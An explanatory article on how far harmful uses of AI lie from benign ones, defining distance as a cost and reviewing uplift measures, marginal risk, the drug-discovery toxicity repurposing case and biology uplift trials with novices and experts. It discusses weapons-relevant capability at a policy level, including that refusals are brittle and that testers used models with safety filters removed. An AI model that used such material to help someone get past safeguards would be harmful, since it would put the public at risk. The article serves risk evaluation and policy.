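# How far harmful uses of AI lie from benign ones, and how the distance is measured

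## What it means for a harmful use to be a small step away

A dual-use capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The idea comes from science policy, where it covers research that has uses in fields such as healthcare or energy but could also help someone make weapons. It now applies to much of what artificial intelligence (AI) can do. For example, software that finds flaws in a program helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Almost any useful ability could conceivably be misused, so the label alone is little help in deciding policy. Much of AI policy instead depends on judging how far the harmful use lies from the benign one, meaning how much more someone with the useful ability would need in order to do the damage.

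A well-known early case comes from drug discovery. A Swiss arms-control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases, to explain how people might misuse drug-discovery software. The company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, took a program that ordinarily steers drug designs away from toxicity and set it to look for toxic ones. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. Urbina says in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

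Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues concluded in their 2022 account that their field needed a "wake-up call". They had produced a list of molecules but had not physically made any of them. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), they asked for discussion at scientific conferences, better ethical training, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and controlled access to models and data.

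Critics soon replied that a computer-generated design is still some way from an actual substance. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what is possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought regulation premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help to develop a weapon. A commentary in The Japan Times (2022) also argued that someone still has to make and test the computer's designs, and cited the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who doubted that those steps would be worth a bad actor's trouble. Elana Fertig, a quantitative scientist at Johns Hopkins, took a middle view, that generating candidates quickly could still speed up the making of a weapon.

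Urbina and Ekins disagreed with their critics less than it seems. They had found that the step from designing drugs to designing toxic molecules was very short, while their critics were talking about the step from a toxic design to a weapon, which the exercise had not addressed. Whether a harmful use is "a small step away" depends on where the step is taken to end.

### Models, weights and safeguards

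An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, classifications or text. Most models today learn to do this from data, and the numbers they learn are called weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send requests to these closed models over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it privately. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months.

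Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, usually to suit it to a particular job. Its adaptation cost is the data, computing, money and skill it takes. A safeguard stops a model from giving help it could give, for example through training that makes it refuse certain requests, or a filter that blocks them. A model that refuses may therefore still have the harmful skill, in which case a user who gets past the refusal doesn't need to train it further. A model that never learned the skill can look the same from outside, but it would have to be taught the skill first.

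Developers compare models with benchmarks, which are standard tests on a fixed set of tasks. A benchmark score measures how a model performs under test conditions, but gives no direct information about the person using the model or what that person would still lack.

The US government has already used a notion of distance in a definition. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, counted a large general-purpose model as "dual-use" if it performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US standards institute, repeats that wording. The definition does not specify who must be able to make the change easily, or whether "easily" means with little money, time or expertise.

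### Distance as a directed cost

A more exact definition treats distance as a cost. Take an actor *a* who has resources *r* and a benign capability *B*. The distance to a harmful outcome *H* is the least extra cost at which that actor can get from *B* to *H* with a success rate of at least *p*:

$$D_{a,r}(B \to H;\, p) = \min_{\pi}\{\text{cost}(\pi) : \pi \text{ takes } a \text{ from } B \text{ to } H \text{ with probability} \geq p\}$$

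Here π is any plan available to the actor, with or without the model. What the actor already owns or knows is part of *r* and adds nothing to the cost. If no plan works, the distance is infinite. If the lowest-cost plan requires more than the actor can raise, that actor can't achieve the outcome, even if others can.

The minimum in this formula is hard to measure. If a tester reaches a safe stand-in for *H*, the distance is no greater than the effort that took. Failure shows much less, because someone more skilled or more patient might know an easier plan. NIST therefore advises evaluators to push a model's performance as high as they can, and to allow for any gap between their own effort and what a determined adversary could put in.

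The distance between benign and harmful use varies greatly with the actor. NIST separates states, which may have many scientists and specialised facilities, from three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone person or small group with malicious intent but little expertise. The same capability can be useful to several of these actors in different ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula, in which a user's effective capability is a function of the user's own capability, the AI's capability, and whatever outside access the two have between them. Nobody has specified the function, but the formula implies that the danger can't be judged from the model's score alone.

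The distance to a harmful use also depends on which outcome is chosen as the endpoint. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed capability thresholds at which a developer would need stronger protections in place. He proposed two for chemical and biological weapons, one for a model that can advise a non-expert and another for a model that can help a moderately resourced state programme deploy something far more damaging. He also observed that the tests in company policies at the time, such as whether a model answers questions about these weapons, were far short of the outcome that worried people. A model can answer every such question and still leave an amateur far from causing that outcome.

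### A harmless example

Suppose a firm has a program that translates Spanish into English and wants one that does the same for Portuguese or Finnish. The new program succeeds if it translates at least 90 of 100 test sentences correctly, and the firm wants a plan with a nine-in-ten chance of success. The numbers are invented.

| | Portuguese | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Translated sentence pairs, at €0.10 each | 20,000 (€2,000) | 400,000 (€40,000) |
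| Computing | €50 | €1,500 |
| Engineer's time, at €400 a day | 2 days (€800) | 30 days (€12,000) |
| Total, starting from the Spanish program | €2,850 | €53,500 |
| Total, starting from nothing | €30,000 | €56,000 |

Finnish is about 19 times as far away as Portuguese when distance is measured in money, 20 times in data, 30 times in computing, and 15 times in working days, so even the ratio depends on which resource is measured. Someone short of money and someone short of time will rank the same obstacles differently.

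If the actor is instead a Finnish publisher with 400,000 translated sentences in its archive, the distance to Finnish drops to €13,500, even though the model is the same. If the firm accepts an even chance of success, perhaps 8,000 Portuguese pairs would be enough, and the cost falls to €1,650. If the firm needs translations that a court will accept, it may have to pay a sworn human translator to sign every page, a cost that more computing would not remove.

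The distance also depends on the direction. If Spanish sentence pairs are free for everyone, a firm with a Portuguese program pays only for computing and two days' work to reach Spanish, €850 in all, while going from Spanish to Portuguese costs €2,850. Evidence about the distance from *B* to *H* is therefore weak evidence about the distance from *H* to *B*, and vice versa. A person who can already do the harmful thing may find the benign version trivial, but that does not make the benign version a shortcut to harm.

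Owning the Spanish program saves a firm €27,150 on the cost of getting a Portuguese program, but only €2,500 on the cost of getting a Finnish one. If somebody put a good Portuguese program online for free, the distance to Portuguese would fall to zero for everybody, and owning the Spanish program would save nothing there.

### Similarity, severity, uplift and marginal risk

Similarity between tasks differs from distance because it is the same in both directions and takes no account of who is doing the work. It can still be useful as a stand-in, since testers who cannot study a dangerous task can usually study a safe one that resembles it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of task similarity for this purpose, with a safe proxy accepted only after it has predicted performance on other, similar tasks. The paper suggests a modest threshold, requiring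 the proxy to explain more than a quarter of the variation in fresh data, which could leave nearly three quarters unexplained.

Severity is how bad the outcome would be. A harm that takes little effort to cause can be slight or catastrophic, and so can one that takes a lot. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Distance affects only the probability, which also depends on how many people would want to try.

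Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio, *U* = HAI/H, where HAI is the performance of a person with AI and H is that of a person without it. If assistance raises a success rate from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, *U* is 5. It is also 5 if the rate rises from 20 per cent to 100 per cent, although people in the second case always succeed and those in the first still fail 95 per cent of the time. Where unaided people never succeed, the ratio goes to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. That is sensible as a warning, but the ratio would mislead as a measure of distance, since going from no successes to one in a thousand also gives infinity.

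In the translation example, uplift is closest to the saving in the last row of the table, and distance is what remains to be done. A harmful outcome can be very near even though the model provides no uplift, because a search engine would have done as well, and a model can help a great deal yet leave the actor far from the outcome. Evaluators do not always separate the two. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking, gives an answer zero on dual use if a harmful actor is "measurably closer to their goal" after reading it. It compares the actor before and after reading, so a fact printed in every textbook could count. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a case study of AI help with monitoring people, favors a test of whether the answer gives a potential attacker a meaningful advantage over information available elsewhere.

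Marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that from existing tools and information, extends this comparison from one person's performance to society's exposure. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a procedure for assessing it, without setting a threshold for how much added risk is acceptable. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) summarises the procedure in six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, assesses the defences that exist without them, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

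How small the step is depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several in use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, and the company's own previous model. Some companies also compare themselves with their competitors. GovAI found that these companies' safety policies let them lower their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI systems from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean.

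A baseline that moves with the industry can hide a rise in risk. If each of twenty successive models adds 3 per cent to some risk, no release looks alarming beside the one before, but the risk ends up about 81 per cent higher. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Percentages can also mislead when the underlying risks differ in size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. Analysts should therefore state the added risk in absolute terms.

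Some critics would drop the concept of marginal risk altogether. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attacks it as a way of justifying unacceptable risk-taking. One commenter gives a hypothetical in which marginal risk is far smaller than total risk. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The total chance is 99.2 per cent, and removing one developer only lowers it to 96 per cent, so each can truthfully claim to add only about three percentage points. This is a good reason to report total risk as well, but not to stop measuring marginal risk, because a regulator needs to know what a model adds to tell a dangerous release from a redundant one.

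### Ladders and gates

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the distance to harm using ladders and gates. A gate marks the point at which a given actor becomes able to bring about a given harm. Its height represents difficulty, not severity, so a high gate may lead to a lesser harm than a low one. The ladder is the actor's resources and expertise. Almost every actor starts with some rungs in place; a state, a criminal organisation or a trained scientist may already have money, materials, staff or a distribution network. AI can add some of the missing rungs by supplying information, writing code or helping to troubleshoot failures. The rungs still missing after that make up the remaining distance.

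Under Musheno's test, an impressive skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. It becomes significantly dangerous when, as a result, more people can cause the harm, or people can cause it much faster, on a larger scale, more reliably or more covertly. An evaluation should therefore identify the harmful outcome and the actor, the steps that actor can already complete, the constraint the model weakens, what changes as a result, and the human and physical constraints that remain. It should also cover whether the same capability strengthens the defence.

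A simple count of what an attack requires of the attacker leaves out this last item, which can change the answer. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud. If models make it easier, early incidents may lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, and so reduce the potential for fraud again. In Musheno's terms, the gate has moved up. A distance measured on the day of a model's release therefore goes out of date as attackers gain tools and defenders respond.

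The same model can bring an actor much closer to causing harm in some fields than in others. Cyber operations take place entirely on computers, so a model can supply a large part of the steps involved. In biology, an actor still needs materials and a laboratory. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised facilities, which no model provides. But a state with a civilian nuclear industry might gain from help that would be useless to a private person.

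The ladder analogy is inaccurate in three ways. Resources are not equally hard to get, so an actor with nine of ten may lack the one that is harder to get than the rest combined. There is also no single order to follow, since a person who lacks one skill can often hire somebody or choose another route. And real plans succeed with some probability, whereas a gate is either reached or not. The cost definition handles these points better, but the ladder is more useful as a reminder to write down what the actor already has. Musheno's own diagram of the ladder is an illustration with no measured units.

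### The small-step argument

The belief that harmful uses lie close to benign ones often serves as a reason against restricting a technology. Set out by its premises, the argument runs:

1. The harmful task uses the same skill as the benign one.
2. Turning the model from one to the other is cheap.
3. Nothing outside the model stands in the way.
4. So whoever restricts the harm restricts the benefit too.

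The claims about skill, adaptation and outside barriers together mean that the distance is small. The conclusion also requires that nobody can hinder the harmful use without also hindering the skill itself.

People can easily claim that a harmful use and a benign one share a skill, because a skill can be described broadly enough to cover both. In the 2022 case, "predicts toxicity" accurately described both a drug company's daily work and the opposite task of seeking out toxic compounds. "Understands chemistry" would cover far more uses, but it is too broad to show that any two are close. NIST warns that performance on one task may be unreliable evidence about another, even when the two appear related, and that inexpensive early tests can suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm. Vaccaro and colleagues add that malicious users, unlike ordinary ones, must conceal their methods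 and often make a system behave in ways its designers never intended. Results from benign collaboration between people and AI may therefore not carry over to malicious use.

To test the claim that a harmful use is a small step from a benign one, researchers can check whether success at the benign task predicts success at a safe task of the same kind and difficulty as the harmful one. Karnofsky calls the most demanding version a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run. For instance, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless project as difficult as the dangerous one. Such a test is slow and expensive. An easier test can still give reassurance if it covers something the harmful task requires, because a model that fails it should also fail the harmful task, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model could complete that task.

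How hard it is to adapt a model for a harmful use depends on what the model already contains. If the model has the skill and only a safeguard holds it back, adaptation may take little effort, and NIST describes safeguards as often brittle. If the developer left the relevant material out of the training data, anyone adapting the model has to supply it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a 2025 study in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the hazardous skill through fine-tuning as models protected by the usual methods applied after training. That result compares defences, but doesn't show whether the cost of overcoming them would stop a well-funded group. The Singapore Consensus also states that nobody yet knows how to estimate rigorously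 the worst that realistic tampering could do.

Figures for adaptation cost would be more informative than general statements if reported with the starting model, the adapter's expertise and the performance reached. They also need updating. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison made at release cannot establish how much harm an open-weight model will later enable, because others keep fine-tuning it and may weaken its protections. The paper cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, as an example of how better reasoning makes misuse more feasible when safeguards are weak.

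The argument most often fails at its premise about outside barriers, which critics of the 2022 exercise directly challenged. Harm to the public usually requires a chain of tasks, and NIST notes that a model may help with only some of them; controls on physical materials may matter more to the real risk than anything the model does. Suppose a project needs five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. The whole project then succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. A model that makes one step certain raises this to 41 per cent, a small gain. But if that step had been impossible before, the same help raises the project's chance of success from zero to 41 per cent. Knowing that a model performs one step very well is therefore of little use without knowing whether that step was the bottleneck.

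Outside barriers also vary in strength. "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" (2022) treats the barrier in its own field as weak, and King's College London quotes its complaint that commercial chemical synthesis is poorly regulated. A barrier that stops a novice may hardly slow a state laboratory. Evidence on this premise has to come from people of known skill carrying out whole tasks, with a comparison group that has ordinary tools. Trials in biology have begun to provide such evidence, and they distinguish between writing a good plan and carrying one out.

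Even if all three premises hold for some actor, the conclusion does not follow, because a restriction can target the user, the purpose, the quantity or the missing material rather than the skill. Ekins and his colleagues wanted to keep their software but control access to it. Prospective users would show their credentials, and an interface could limit what each of them obtained. CSIS recommends more generally that each safeguard target the specific barrier that AI is weakening. In biology, this might mean that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. If filtering or later training can remove a harmful skill and leave related skills intact, a developer can even restrict the skill itself with little effect on everyone else.

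Defenders of the small-step argument can fairly reply that restricting a purpose requires knowing it. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* shows why this is difficult. The same code may serve a safety officer or a stalker, and the model has no way to check how its output is used. Credentials help, but requiring them shuts out honest people who have none. Testing the conclusion requires measuring how much ability a restriction takes from would-be abusers and how much it takes from everyone else. A study that reports only how many harmful requests a model refuses leaves out the effect on other users.

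A company that runs a model on its own machines can check users, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if it misjudged the danger. Once it releases the weights publicly, it can do none of this for the copies. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a developer should not justify each open release by comparing it with the last. Protection against misuse of an open-weight model depends on what the model learned before release and on the strength of barriers outside the model.

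## What a model adds to a person's ability: trials in biology

Uplift trials in biology set safe tasks that need some of the skills for making a biological weapon, and compare people who can use an AI model with similar people who can't. In February 2026, two teams published trials of large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their results seem to conflict. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that people with little experience of biology did far better on computer-based problems when they could use LLMs. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no significant gain from LLMs when novices had to finish a series of tasks in a real laboratory.

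### Four measures of uplift

Researchers express uplift as a difference, a ratio, an odds ratio or an amount of time saved. The same result can look quite different in each. In the laboratory trial, 53 of 77 people with models succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent), against 42 of 76 people without them (55 per cent). Writing $p_1$ for the success rate with models and $p_0$ for the rate without them gives:

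| Measure | Calculation | Uplift in growing cells |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | $p_1 - p_0$ | 13.6 percentage points |
| Ratio | $p_1 / p_0$ | 1.25 |
| Odds ratio | $\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$ | 1.79 |
| Time saved | average time without models, minus average time with them | 6.0 days |

The difference means about 14 more people in every hundred succeeded. It is the most useful of these measures for judging risk, because multiplying it by the number of people who attempt a task gives the number of extra successes. A ratio alone can't give that number, because it leaves out the starting rate.

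Odds are the number of successes per failure, here 53 to 24 with models and 42 to 34 without. Odds ratios suit statistical methods that adjust for differences between people and between questions, but readers easily mistake them for ratios of success rates. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common. In this example, the success rate was 25 per cent higher with models, while the odds were 79 per cent higher.

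Time saved matters most for people who would have succeeded anyway. Hong and colleagues averaged the days to success over a period of about 53 days, counting anyone who had not succeeded by the end as having taken the whole period. The average was 33.3 days with models and 39.3 without. The six-day gap therefore reflects both faster work and a higher chance of finishing.

### How a trial is built

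A trial measures the distance between benign and harmful uses only for the kind of people it recruits. Hong and colleagues admitted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so the typical "novice" was an inexperienced science student rather than a random member of the public.

The comparison group sets the baseline. In the laboratory trial, it could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific databases. It could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email, messaging and all AI tools. These rules isolate the model's contribution, but they also remove a source of help that a real novice would have, since anyone can write to an expert with a plausible story. If both groups had been able to contact experts, the model might have added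 less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measures uplift in its own biology tests against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker, and this fixed date keeps the baseline from rising with every release.

The outcome can be a finished piece of work, a correct answer or an expert's score for a written plan. Researchers who pick an outcome after seeing the data can usually find one that favours their view, so careful teams register their choice in advance. They also hide from assessors which participants had the model. Participants always know whether they have it, and their expectations may affect how hard they try.

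Researchers must also decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. A trial with safeguards measures the help an ordinary user would get, while one without them comes closer to measuring what the model can do. Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, and Anthropic generally gives its testers a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. Zhang and colleagues left the normal safeguards in place.

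### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, and is the largest public experiment of its kind. Its 153 participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using models.

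Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out which methods, equipment and materials they needed, choosing from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together these stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and success at them was the main outcome, registered in advance.

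| Task | Internet and models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without:

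$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} = \frac{0.0519}{0.0658} \approx 0.79$$

The trial gives no evidence of uplift on its main outcome. People with access to models were about a fifth less likely to finish than people without it. The *P* value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76 per cent of the time. It does not measure the probability that models are useless.

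Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two people can reverse the result because there were so few completions. If one more person with models had finished and one fewer without, the ratio would have been 1.23. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. A fourfold or fivefold improvement would fit the data poorly. The interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 fewer completions per hundred people to 6.9 more.

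Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rate they saw, they estimate that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the internet group's 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent. They estimate that it had about a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for the difficulty of each task and the skill of each person. The estimated improvement was 1.32-fold for the core sequence (95 per cent interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a hypothetical "typical" task of the same kind, it was 1.42-fold (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. The 1.42 figure is an estimate for a single task, not for finishing the sequence. The team chose this analysis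 after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one.

The cell-growing task showed the clearest sign of uplift. The difference just missed statistical significance among all participants (*P* = 0.059) but reached it among the 128 who attended regularly, of whom 80 per cent succeeded with a model and 62.5 per cent without one (*P* = 0.025). The team did not correct for testing several tasks, which makes it more likely that at least one result would look significant by chance.

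People with models also got further before they failed. When the team divided four of the tasks into steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps within a task are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step has passed the third, so an early lead tends to carry through. Still, the pattern held across all four tasks, and the estimated probability that models really helped was between 81 and 96 per cent for each. If models get more people past the early steps, some of those people might finish given longer than eight weeks.

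The same people tended to succeed at task after task. If success at each core task had been independent of the others, the rates in the table would imply about one finisher in the internet group and one or two in the group with models. The actual numbers were five and four. People succeeded at several tasks partly because they had to grow cells before they could try to produce a virus, but ability probably mattered too. Those who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were considerably more likely to succeed at growing cells. The average effect on 153 novices may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on the most able of them, who are also the most likely to finish.

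Most experts had expected more uplift. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The median prediction was that 12 per cent would finish without models and 27 per cent with them. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30 and 40 per cent, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, predicted 8 and 16 per cent. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

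Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if a later trial found that 25 per cent of participants finished with models and 5 per cent without. That fivefold uplift in the laboratory only about doubled the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk, to 0.7 per cent, presumably because they saw other obstacles between a skilled novice and an outbreak.

Earlier hands-on studies were either short or pilots with ten or fewer people. One pilot, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, split ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups, one with only the internet and one that also had an OpenAI reasoning model. With ten people, even a large effect is hard to distinguish from chance, so the pilot is more useful as a test of the method than as a measure of uplift.

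The larger trial is already old by the field's standards. GPT-5, the most notable model released while it was running, reached participants only about two weeks before the end. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counts four new frontier models launched during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. The co-author proposes running such trials about every six months and using the results to check the quicker benchmark tests that developers run on each model. When Parry and colleagues asked about a repeat with 2026 models, the median forecaster expected only 7 per cent of participants given models to finish, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. These forecasters had just greatly overestimated uplift, and may have overcorrected.

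### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one long task each, either with models or with only the internet.

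Overall, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without models to over 17 per cent with them, roughly three and a half times as high. This is a large uplift, but novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong. The published results describe them as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio, and the success rates suggest that 4.16 is an odds ratio too.

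On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5 per cent without models and 28 per cent with them, and on one about human pathogens they scored 10 and 41 per cent. Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three. But the experts worked under much tighter limits, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, so the comparison doesn't show that a novice with a model knows more than a virologist.

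The models made no clear difference on one set, a long virology design problem on which the internet group scored 58 per cent and the group with models 53. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this meant participants had only to read the right source, not find it. If so, much of the models' value elsewhere lay in finding information. Participants had also accidentally missed part of the instructions, so the result is uncertain.

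Models alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the average novice with models scored 25 per cent, while the best model alone scored 49 per cent. The main exception was a difficult general test, Humanity's Last Exam, where people with models scored 28 per cent and the best model scored 21 per cent. A few participants had found questions from that test online, which may have helped them.

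Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. But some of them may never have met a refusal, and some participants had experience in testing models. The figure is good evidence that safeguards rarely got in the way of these particular questions, but weaker evidence about requests with a more obviously harmful aim.

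Another limit is that the many answers to the written questions came from only ten participants, whose abilities and habits affected every result. Alternating the conditions helps, since each person is compared with themselves, but ten people can't represent novices in general.

### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with its models, contain the most recent trials with experts. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic gave PhD-level biologists with no weapons or biodefence background 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but already published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

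Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in their protocols, and ten using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol. Even the best attempt had two critical failures, and one is enough to ruin the procedure. Anthropic had decided it would consider an average below 1.8 notable, and it warns that a significant gap would remain between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

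Averages from groups this small also vary for reasons unrelated to the model. People using Claude Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people using its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had the same 16 hours but could spread them over four days instead of three.

In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on a beneficial task, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. It paired each of six PhD-level biologists with someone skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

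Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average. The teams took 16 hours, or two eight-hour working days, which implies they worked about 36 times as fast. But no team did the exercise without a model, so the time saved was estimated rather than measured. No one tested whether the plans would work, either.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 with two specialist teams and three generalist ones. This time the specialists did marginally better, but the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists'. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. With so few teams, the change in order since June could easily be due to chance. Both rounds suggest that a strong model can make up for much of what a trained biologist lacks in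 a neighbouring speciality, at least in written work.

Results were less striking when the goal was harmful. Five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to develop catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but Anthropic found it weakest at the physical stages of acquiring materials and production.

### Why results on paper and in the laboratory diverge

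In computer-based tests, experts write the questions, and their technical language helps a model retrieve the relevant knowledge. Novices in a laboratory start with a goal and have to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that they may also fail to recognise an incomplete or mistaken reply, or to see what to ask next.

Another common explanation is tacit skill, the practical ability that people acquire by doing and watching and can't easily put into words, such as keeping their hands steady or recognizing whether cells look healthy. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits the idea that people learn such skills better from demonstrations than from text.

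But tacit skill can't be the whole explanation. Growing cells depends heavily on it, yet models seemed to help most with that task. Novices without models also did better at growing cells than the researchers had expected. The only task on which the group with models did slightly worse was assembling DNA, much of which involves choosing the right sequences and materials. The models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, even though this looks like work a language model should be good at. People with models first requested materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones.

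On a written test, a mistake like this loses one mark and doesn't affect the next question. In a laboratory, later steps depend on earlier ones, so the same mistake can waste days. Overconfidence adds to the problem. When novices with models told Zhang and colleagues that they were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. The figure for novices without models was about 35 per cent, so models made people's confidence somewhat more reliable, but still not reliable enough for them to judge which instructions to trust.

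People may also fail to draw out what a model knows. On many of the written tests, models scored higher alone than novices did when using them. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of an experiment could have helped a model find what had gone wrong. Better training for users might narrow the gap, but there is little evidence for this. Participants who used models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

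Materials explain less of the gap than one might expect, because the researchers supplied them. Hong and colleagues also gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, so participants did not have to set one up. They simplified some tasks and let participants do them separately rather than as one continuous project. Outside a trial, a person would have to do the work that was left out, which would add to the distance with or without a model. Completing the three core tasks would have shown useful skills, but not the ability to build a dangerous virus alone.

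Other features of the trial may have made models look less useful than they could be. Participants could work only during sessions and had eight weeks to learn two unfamiliar skills, laboratory biology and using a model well. A determined person could take longer, and developers may build tools that make models easier to use. The co-author writing for METR says researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

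### Novices, experts and the people in between

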